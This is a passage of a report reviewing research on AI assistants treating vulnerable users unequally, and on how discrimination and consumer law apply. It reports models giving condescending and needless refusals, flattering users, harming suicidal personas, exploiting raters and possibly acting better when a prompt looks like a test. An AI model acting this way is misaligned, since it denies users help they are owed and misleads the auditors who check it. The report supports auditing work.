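Eloundou and colleagues also looked for pairs of replies that reinforced a harmful stereotype. For example, one user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a woman gets teaching projects and a man gets engineering ones, the judge might call the pair a harmful stereotype. This could happen by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which the reverse happened, with the woman getting engineering projects and the man getting teaching ones.

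In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs. It was highest for story requests, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task.

Gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before reinforcement learning as after it. In the feedback experiments described earlier, training on ratings taught chatbots to exploit users whose ratings they could game. Training on preferences can evidently reduce one kind of unequal harm and create another, depending on what it rewards.

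The results for race are less certain than those for gender. The judge's ratings of harmful stereotypes had a correlation with average human ratings of 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of black and white users, and only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white users. A name also gives little information about whether someone is lonely, in debt or easy to mislead, so the study didn't test for selective exploitation.

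### Adding a biography

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) gave models much more explicit information about the user. It put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The paper appeared at AAAI in 2026, but the models it tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the smallest Llama 3) date from 2024 or earlier.

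On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education, and for non-native speakers of English, than when there was no biography. On the science questions, Claude 3 Opus did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drop could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little education.

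Claude 3 Opus refused to answer those users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other models, GPT-4 (0.03%) and Llama 3 (1.83%), refused them slightly less often than when there was no biography.

The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with under 1% of those to highly educated users. One reply included "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words". Claude also refused to discuss topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks with less educated users from Iran or Russia.

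Some of these refusals look like misplaced caution. In one, Claude wrote that it might mislead the user because the question used terms that seemed outside their experience in a small village. Nobody gains from such a reply, so this is discrimination or unequal quality of service rather than exploitation. But the users who got less accurate answers were also the least able to notice the errors.

The comparison with no biography mixes two changes, adding both a biography and signs of poor education. A biography of similar length for a well-educated native speaker is a better control. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested such users too, and the difference in condescension suggests that the biography's content mattered a great deal.

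### Why the two studies can both be right

The OpenAI study found almost no difference between groups and the biography study found a lot, but they gave the models different information about the user. A first name is a weak clue to gender or race, while the biographies stated the user's education and command of English outright. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a judge rating the overall quality of everyday replies could overlook a small factual error that an exam question would expose. The most striking refusals in the biography study came from Claude 3 Opus, which OpenAI didn't test.

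Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, isolated the effect of the cue. They asked seven models the same questions, on subjects such as health, salaries and personal conflicts, and conveyed the user's gender, race or age in six different ways. For each way, they made 24 comparisons, one for every combination of task and trait. These are the results for three of them:

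| Source of information about the user | Comparisons with significant differences |
|---|---|
| A name in the operator's instructions to the model | 1 of 24 |
| An earlier conversation written by a real person | 9 of 24 |
| An explicit statement by the user | 20 of 24 |

This fits both earlier studies. It also suggests that tests that use explicit statements overstate what happens in ordinary use, since few people mention their race when asking about a headache. Weeber and colleagues think a model may interpret such a statement as a request for a tailored answer.

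The cue used to signal a user's group can change which group does better. On two tasks, stating the user's race explicitly reversed the pattern that real conversations usually produced for black and white users. Real conversations made a difference in nine comparisons, and another cue reproduced exactly the same differences in only two of them. An auditor who relies on one convenient cue could therefore report a bias that most users never encounter while missing one that affects them.

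### Memory and earlier conversations

Context can change a reply even when demographic traits don't. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, with and without the students' conversations as context. They had adapted the conflicts from posts on Reddit, where users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

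In another version, the context was a memory profile, a summary of what the model had learned about the student, along with an instruction to personalise the reply:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
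| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues found that some of the increase occurred even without information about the user. Adding unrelated conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An auditor testing a lonely user's chat history should therefore compare it with someone else's history of about the same length, because using a blank chat would overstate the effect of the loneliness cue.

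The students' gender and political views made no significant difference to sycophancy. This is weak evidence that demographic traits don't matter, because a real difference would have to be large to show up among 38 people. All of them were college students, so the study couldn't compare education levels. The literature review in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites research with the opposite result, in which Hispanic personas (invented users) got especially sycophantic replies.

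### Companion apps and users in crisis

Other researchers start with vulnerable personas and count the harmful replies. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, created six suicidal personas, ranging from a teenage boy to an elderly widow. A language model played each persona in conversations of 20 turns with companion apps and general assistants. An LLM judge then looked for nine harmful behaviours, such as discouraging professional help or giving advice on methods. This table shows how many of the 120 conversations with each assistant contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour:

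| Assistant | Conversations with five or more instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one instance in 46.7% of conversations, so how safe it looks depends heavily on the threshold.

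The differences between products are alarming, but they aren't cue effects. Every persona was suicidal, so the study can't show whether the apps treat suicidal users worse than other people. Character.AI's bully character, for example, presumably also insults users who aren't suicidal.

The closest comparison to a paired test uses two versions of each persona, one thinking about suicide and the other planning it. For GPT-5.5, the share of conversations with five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3% to 10% when the persona had a plan. For Grok 4.3, it rose from 65% to 100%. The increased danger apparently made GPT-5.5 more careful and Grok 4.3 worse, but Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may have reacted to the more explicit language and that the simulated user may also have behaved differently.

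Recognising a crisis didn't guarantee a safe response. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, and about the same share contained five or more harmful instances. An operator that reports only how well its assistant detects vulnerable users could therefore give a very misleading impression of how the assistant treats them.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with nine personas. Each persona had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the "incel" community of men who resent their lack of sexual relationships. Each first exchanged 40 ordinary messages with the app, because companion apps can behave differently once they have a history with a user. Then the conversation moved to risky subjects.

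Overall, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, but the rate was 62.5% when personas with eating disorders talked about compensating for food they had eaten, and 56.2% when those with post-traumatic stress talked about using drugs or alcohol. An average over all vulnerable users would hide these high rates. The study also had no persona without a problem for comparison, although five of its 25 scenarios were the same for every persona and would have suited one.

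Juneja and Lomidze's figure is a share of replies, so it is not comparable to a harm rate, which is a share of conversations. If each reply independently had a 15.2% chance of being harmful, about 92% of 15-turn conversations would contain at least one harmful reply. The true share is probably lower, because harmful replies cluster in certain scenarios.

### What paired tests miss

Users differ in how they write as well as in what their profiles contain. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a language model to translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then tested 34 open-weight models on 5,000 of the translations. The models' responses had weaker vocabulary and organisation when the requests did, but the models didn't copy spelling mistakes.

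An LLM judge also gave lower scores to replies to less fluent requests. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency raised the reply's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. These effects are small, but they can add up for someone whose English is weak in several ways. Some of the difference may come from the requests themselves, because a poorly developed request gives the model less information. A test that changes only the user's name would miss this problem, since both requests in each pair have the same wording.

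Long conversations are hard to pair. Eloundou and colleagues used only first messages, because a different first reply could lead the user to write something different next. A simulated user can keep the conversation going, as in the crisis tests, but the two conversations soon contain different requests. The auditor can then compare the outcomes but can't tell which message caused the difference. An assistant that makes users dependent on it over several months could pass any test of single messages.

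Simulated people can also be caricatures. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are exaggerated, which may have inflated the results. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared real survey respondents with language models playing respondents. The models reacted to every demographic detail in their instructions. They roughly reproduced the real differences by job role and education but added a small gender difference that was absent among the real people. A simulated widow may similarly behave more stereotypically than a real widow, giving the assistant an unusually obvious cue.

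Errors by LLM judges can hide part of a real cue effect or create a false one. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Assistant A's true harm rates of 12% and 2% would be measured as 14% and 6.5%, shrinking the measured cue effect from 10 points to 7.5. Now suppose an assistant's true harm rate is 2% for everyone, but the judge can see the cue and wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies when the cue is present, compared with 5% when it is absent. The measured rates would be 11.4% with the cue and 6.5% without it, a false cue effect of about 5 points.

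When Eloundou and colleagues told the judge which reply went to which group, it labelled almost every difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups. But Kempermann and colleagues showed that a judge with no information about the user can't tell when ordinary advice is dangerous for a particular person. One solution is to give the judge the vulnerable user's profile for both replies, without revealing which reply the assistant wrote with the cue. Any difference in scores would then come from the replies.

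Checks on the judges are often limited. For example, Liao and colleagues asked six experts whether they agreed with the definitions of harmful behaviour, but this doesn't show that the judge applied those definitions correctly.

Results also depend on the version of the assistant. Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), a connection for software developers, whereas the public uses apps with extra instructions and features. Klem and Peters compared 57,000 replies from the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The apps were generally more sycophantic, so API tests may underestimate the problem.

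Part of their study was a paired test. They described the same personal conflict from each side and counted how often the model told both people that they weren't at fault. A model that sides with both is adapting its verdict to the user, whoever was right. DeepSeek did this in 43% of cases through its app and 82.3% through its API, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Finally, a model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. A biography pasted above an exam question looks artificial, and so does a persona with every warning sign of suicide. If the model is more careful in both halves of a pair, both measured harm rates will be too low. If only the half with the cue looks like a test, an assistant that exploits vulnerable users could appear to take extra care with them. Auditors can reduce this risk by putting the cue where it would normally occur, such as in the assistant's memory,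 and by using requests from real conversations.

### Differences that users are owed

A paired test can also mislead if the auditor assumes that the two replies should be the same, because the correct answer sometimes depends on the group. For example, American law allows a synagogue to prefer Jewish candidates for some posts, and a shop that bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups identically.

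Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which called for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them the same. They scored models on two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

A good model needs high scores on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero on difference awareness. One that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness.

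GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95% on older fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on the new measures. Telling models to avoid bias usually made them worse at recognising legitimate differences. Some of the questions, such as whether to make a special effort to recruit black managers, depend on contested values. Wang and colleagues say that anyone who rejects those values can leave out the relevant benchmarks.

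Models may have this ability even if it is hard to elicit. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether the situation justified different treatment before answering the question. This produced the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They suspect that models otherwise default to equal treatment as a shortcut. But giving the models the correct decision didn't always improve their answers, so recognising that a difference matters isn't enough to respond to it correctly.

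Vulnerable users sometimes need a different reply. An assistant that gives everyone the same fasting tips, including users with eating disorders, would get a perfect score on a test that compares only wording. The cue effect avoids this mistake because it compares harm. The ideal reply to a vulnerable user differs in whatever way makes it safer, without the condescension or needless refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

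### What developers could publish

Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their work had led OpenAI to add internal evaluations to help its teams track and reduce stereotypes. A low score on such an evaluation suggests that the assistant rarely stereotypes users by name, but it doesn't show how the assistant treats people who are grieving, broke or dependent on it. To show that, a developer would have to publish harm rates with and without cues that the user is in each of these situations, and report them separately for requests where the user's weakness could be profitable. It should also test the app that people actually use, with its memory switched on.

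Outsiders can already do some of this. Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions ChatGPT used to pass a user's profile to the model, so that other researchers could test any profile. Their own experiments used sentences such as "My name is Ashley" as the profile. An auditor could replace that with "My husband died in March and I live alone".

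## Discrimination law and unequal effects

Suppose an auditor runs that last test and finds that the assistant gives the widow worse advice. In the United States, the operator probably hasn't broken any discrimination law, because no federal statute prohibits discrimination against people for being bereaved or lonely. It might have broken one if she was applying for a loan, since federal credit law prohibits discrimination based on marital status.

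Discrimination law compares groups much as the fairness criteria do. But it applies mainly in certain fields, such as jobs and housing, and only to protected classes, which are groups defined by a trait such as race or sex. Since 2025, the federal government has been abandoning the part of this law that deals with unequal effects.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as refusing to hire women. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected class. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that disparate impact doesn't require conscious intent, but that an employer isn't liable if business necessity justifies the practice.

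The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company had kept black workers at a North Carolina plant in its labouring department. Its better departments already required a high school diploma, and on the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, the company added two aptitude tests. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. White employees hired before these requirements were doing the work well without a diploma. The Court ruled unanimously against the company because it hadn't shown that the requirements were related to the jobs.

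Congress amended Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991 to include the disparate-impact doctrine, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. A worker must first make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer, by identifying a particular practice and showing that it causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

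The search for a less discriminatory alternative could be demanding for AI, because developers usually have several versions of a system. If two versions of a hiring assistant choose equally good staff but one has a smaller gap between men and women, the employer may have trouble defending its use of the other.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for disparities. They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four fifths of the highest group's rate.

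For example, 16 of 25 white candidates and 3 of 8 black candidates passed a 2003 exam for fire captains in New Haven, Connecticut. The pass rates were 64% and 37.5%, so the ratio was 0.59, below 0.8. But if two more black candidates had passed, the ratio would have been 0.98. With so few candidates, a gap at least this large in favour of the white candidates would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The guidelines allow for small numbers, and courts often ask whether a disparity is statistically significant.

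Demographic parity requires equal rates, whereas the four-fifths rule tolerates some inequality and measures it as a ratio:

| Good outcome | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio | Passes four-fifths rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a job | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 0.50 | No |
| Getting a job | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 0.83 | Yes |
| Avoiding harm from an assistant | 93.7% | 97.2% | 3.6 points | 0.96 | Yes |

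The last row shows the earlier hypothetical assistant, which harmed 6.34% of group A and 2.78% of group B. It passes easily, although it harms group A at more than twice the rate of group B. Any assistant that harms fewer than 20% of users in every group will pass, even if all the victims are in one group. The rule suits hiring, where the good outcome is often scarce, but it is nearly useless for detecting rare harms.

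### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU and UK law call the equivalent doctrine indirect discrimination. It covers a neutral rule or practice that puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law describes proportionate means as "appropriate and necessary".

The European Court of Justice set out this test in Bilka-Kaufhaus (1986). A German department store excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers avoided working late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court held that the exclusion had to meet a real need of the business, be suitable for meeting it and be necessary for that purpose. British courts also weigh the damage to the disadvantaged group against the organisation's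 needs, so the severity of the harm matters, which a comparison of rates does not measure.

In the UK, people claiming indirect discrimination don't have to explain why a rule or practice puts their group at a disadvantage. In Essop v. Home Office (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of their white colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court ruled that they could still bring a claim. This would help people challenging an AI system whose developer can't explain its behaviour.

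### How the doctrines compare with fairness criteria

| Legal doctrine | Most similar measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Paired test | The claimant must prove intent |
| Direct discrimination (UK) | Paired test | Only protected traits count |
| Disparate impact (US) | Demographic parity | An employer can justify a gap |
| Indirect discrimination (EU and UK) | Demographic parity | A proportionate practice is lawful despite the gap |

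A paired test fits British law especially well. In James v. Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people of pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because he would have got in free if he had been a woman. On this reasoning, a claimant wouldn't need to show the intent behind an assistant's response.

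In the US, a policy that openly uses a protected trait counts as intentional discrimination even if no one involved is hostile. It is less clear whose intent matters when an assistant has learned to respond differently to different names and nobody at the company decided that it should.

Equalized odds has a partial legal counterpart. When a job requires special skills, American courts often compare only qualified people from each group, much as equal opportunity in lending is measured only among applicants who would repay a loan. But the law does not generally require equal error rates.

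Calibration can conflict with the law. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), an employer made women contribute about 15% more than men to a pension fund because women live longer on average. The prediction was accurate for women as a group, but the Supreme Court held that charging individual women more was sex discrimination. An algorithm that adds sex to its inputs to improve calibration could be unlawful for the same reason.

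### Why most chats fall outside the law

Title VII covers employment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. According to HUD (2026), the Fair Housing Act covers selling, renting and financing homes, along with other housing-related activities. A landlord's chatbot that discourages families from applying is therefore probably covered, but a general assistant that tells a user she can't afford to move may not be. Federal law also bans some discrimination in places such as hotels and restaurants, but courts disagree about how far similar rules protecting disabled people apply to online services.

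Even in a field that discrimination law covers, the trait that makes a user vulnerable may not be protected. Credit regulations have long treated businesses that regularly refer people to lenders as creditors under the discrimination ban, so they could cover an assistant that promotes payday lenders, as assistants did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. But the users in that experiment were vulnerable because they urgently needed money. The closest credit law comes to protecting the poor is protecting people whose income comes from public assistance.

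Disability law comes closer to covering vulnerability because severe depression or an eating disorder can qualify as a disability. But the Americans with Disabilities Act expressly excludes compulsive gambling.

California's Unruh Act applies to businesses of every kind, but it has much the same gap. In Harris v. Capital Growth Investors (1991), low-income women challenged a landlord who required tenants to earn three times the rent. The California Supreme Court held that the act didn't prohibit discrimination based on economic status. It also rejected the argument that the rule was unlawful because it affected women more than men, since the act generally requires intentional discrimination.

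Britain's Equality Act covers services to the public, paid or free, so it very probably applies to a general AI assistant. Its protected traits include disability, race and sex, but not poverty, loneliness or lack of education. Its ban on age discrimination in services protects only adults, so a 15-year-old treated worse than a 40-year-old couldn't rely on it. EU-wide rules against discrimination in services cover race and sex. The EU's rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation apply only to work, though many member states go further.

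A vulnerable user might still have a claim if vulnerability is more common in her protected class. But she would have to rely on the difference in harm between demographic groups, which is usually far smaller than the difference between vulnerable users and everyone else.

### The federal retreat since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and pushed them to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements, according to The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*. It also asked the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

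An executive order can't repeal a statute, so its effect differs by field:

| Field | Federal action | What limits its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Low priority for enforcement from April 2025 | Title VII still includes disparate impact, and workers can sue |
| Federally funded programmes | Justice Department rule in force from December 10, 2025 | The ban on intentional discrimination remains |
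| Housing | Proposal of January 14, 2026 to remove HUD's disparate-impact rules | A 2015 Supreme Court ruling recognises the doctrine |
| Credit | Rule in force from July 21, 2026 | Courts may interpret the statute differently |

The Department of Justice (2025) based its rule partly on what it considers the original meaning of Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. Akerman's *The Department of Justice’s Final Rule Eliminates Liability for Disparate Impact Discrimination* explains that the department will no longer act against these recipients over unintentional effects. Victims had depended on the government to enforce the disparate-impact regulations because the Supreme Court ruled in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce them. The Department of Transportation has adopted a similar rule, and in July 2026 the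 Education Department rescinded its standard for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued the credit rule after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau had never before taken the position that the credit statute doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not agree. Since 2024, the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation, so the bureau's view may carry less weight than it would have before.

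In housing, the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in the Inclusive Communities case (2015). HUD can withdraw its own regulations, but it can't overturn that decision.

States can also continue to enforce their own laws. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain in force, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

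### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to take care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems. xAI sued to stop it. The Department of Justice argued in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

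Colorado's law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, the state replaced it with a narrower one that removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). In July 2026, a federal proposal against state AI laws still mentioned the old law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

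The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies when an automated system materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. A company that uses such a system must tell people about it. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and let them correct wrong data. They can also request human review where commercially reasonable.

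The act confirms that developers and users of these systems can be liable under existing discrimination law, and that using an automated system is no defence. It doesn't require companies to measure gaps between groups. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies will often have 60 days to fix a violation first.

Most assistants will be exempt. The act excludes technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. ZwillGen, a law firm, expects most general-purpose chatbots to qualify for this exclusion. The act also excludes advertising and "differentiated product recommendations", so it wouldn't apply to an assistant that recommends overpriced flights to only some users. Colorado has a separate new law on conversational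 AI.

The details of the rules were still changing in autumn 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that businesses should get at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. The state had offered only to initially focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

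California's rules on automated decisions, made under its privacy law, also take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that these rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas Colorado's law also covers systems that assist a person. They also cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as handling the data of 100,000 consumers or households a year. But California gives people more control, because a business must generally let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. Neither state's rules would normally help a lonely user who gets bad advice from an assistant, because the assistant isn't granting or denying her a loan, home or job.

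### Arguments about liability for unequal effects

The main objection to disparate-impact liability is that it encourages deliberate discrimination. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that it forces organisations to adopt race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes, and that this violates the guarantee of equal treatment. An employer who fears a lawsuit may find it cheaper to hire by quota than to prove that a test is job-related. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court warned about quotas and said that a statistical disparity isn't enough for liability unless the challenged policy caused it. Corbett-Davies and Goel's statistical objection also applies, since a single reasonable standard can produce different rates in different groups.

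Supporters reply that intent is hard to prove and that a practice can exclude people needlessly even if nobody intends it to. Duke Power introduced its tests on the day that open discrimination became illegal, yet the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose. In housing, Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that HUD's change could narrow one of the few remaining ways to challenge structural barriers. The argument about intent is particularly strong for AI, because an assistant trained on user ratings could learn to serve speakers of one dialect badly without anyone wanting it to. Under a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination, nobody might be held responsible.

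The constitutional objection seems strongest when an organisation closes a gap by applying different rules to different races, and is much weaker when the remedy is the same for everyone. For example, Duke Power could have complied by dropping its tests, and an operator could stop its assistant from recommending overpriced flights to any user.

### The legal risk of measuring or correcting a gap

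An employer that tries to correct an unequal effect can itself break discrimination law. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the city had discriminated against them by race. The Court held that the city could lawfully discard the results only if it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

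Some technical remedies are illegal in hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. Hardt and colleagues' method, which achieves equalized odds by setting a separate cut-off for each group, would therefore be unlawful if an employer applied it to race or sex on such tests. The CFPB's new rule also restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that for-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected traits to define eligibility, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says this practically eliminates such programmes.

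Measuring a gap is usually legally safer than correcting it with group-specific rules, but it can still be difficult. Outside mortgage lending, credit regulations have generally barred lenders from asking about race or sex, except to test their own compliance. A company that finds a gap and does nothing may also have created evidence against itself. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, give employers some incentive to test their automated systems for bias, because a court can consider whether they did.

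Paired tests avoid much of this difficulty because the auditor invents the users, so doesn't need data on anyone's real race or sex. Giving indebted or grieving users extra care carries little risk under discrimination law, because debt and grief generally aren't protected traits. An operator that adjusts its assistant for age or disability has to be more careful, although British law expressly permits treating disabled people more favourably than others.

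## Laws against exploiting vulnerable people

A company can break the law by taking advantage of people who are in debt or grieving, even though debt and grief generally aren't protected traits. Laws against exploitation and deception focus on how a practice affects the people it reaches, so a claimant rarely has to show that another group fared better. The main exception is Britain's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to check whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others.

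### The European Union's ban

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. The ban applies both to companies that supply a system and to those that use it in their business. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

There seems to be no published decision applying this ban to a chatbot. The best indication of how regulators would interpret it is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which aren't binding. A system breaks the rule only if it meets every condition in this table and a plausible causal link connects them:

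| Condition | Example that could qualify | Example that wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Heavy debt | Loneliness |
| Exploitation of that vulnerability | Advertising predatory loans to desperate people in poor postcodes | An app that disabled people find hard to use |
| An objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | A toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges | A trivial influence |
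| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Loss of an older person's savings | Brief discomfort while giving up smoking |

The vulnerability has to result from belonging to one of the listed groups. "Age" covers everyone under 18, as well as older people whose mental capacities have declined. "Disability" covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

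According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament added social and economic situations to the vulnerabilities covered by Article 5(1)(b) during the negotiations. These situations include extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and may include temporary unemployment. But the Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, and the same reasoning would probably exclude grief. A companion chatbot that pleads only with lonely users would therefore probably not break the article, but an assistant that pushes payday loans on people already deep in debt might.

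### Exploitation, distortion and harm

The European Commission defines exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. If biased training data leads a system to serve poor people badly without anyone targeting them, this isn't automatically exploitation. It becomes exploitation if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but doesn't take appropriate corrective measures. An internal audit that reveals such problems could therefore change a company's legal position even if the assistant stayed the same.

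Distorting someone's behaviour means substantially influencing it, whether or not anyone intended this. Unlike the AI Act's separate ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require that the system impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. This matters for people who understand that an offer is bad but have no good alternative, such as a tenant who needs a loan by Friday.

Suppose an operator has tried two versions of an assistant on randomly chosen users. One version lists every way to cover an unpaid bill, and the other recommends a payday loan. These are the shares of users who took out the loan:

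| Users | Neutral list | Recommendation | Effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily indebted | 3% | 24% | +21 points |
| Others | 2% | 3% | +1 point |

The 21-point effect is evidence that the recommendation distorted the behaviour of indebted users. The contrast with other users isn't legally necessary, but it helps show that the recommendation worked because of the debt. A regulator couldn't ethically run this experiment on real debtors, but companies often compare versions of a product this way and may already have the data.

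Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the victims are. The Commission says a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children, and it recommends precaution when the danger is uncertain. It also suggests charging poorer customers more for the same insurance can be a significant burden. The extra $750 for a sponsored flight in the travel experiments might therefore count as significant harm to someone with $5,000 but not to someone with $200,000.

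### An assistant that nobody designed to exploit people

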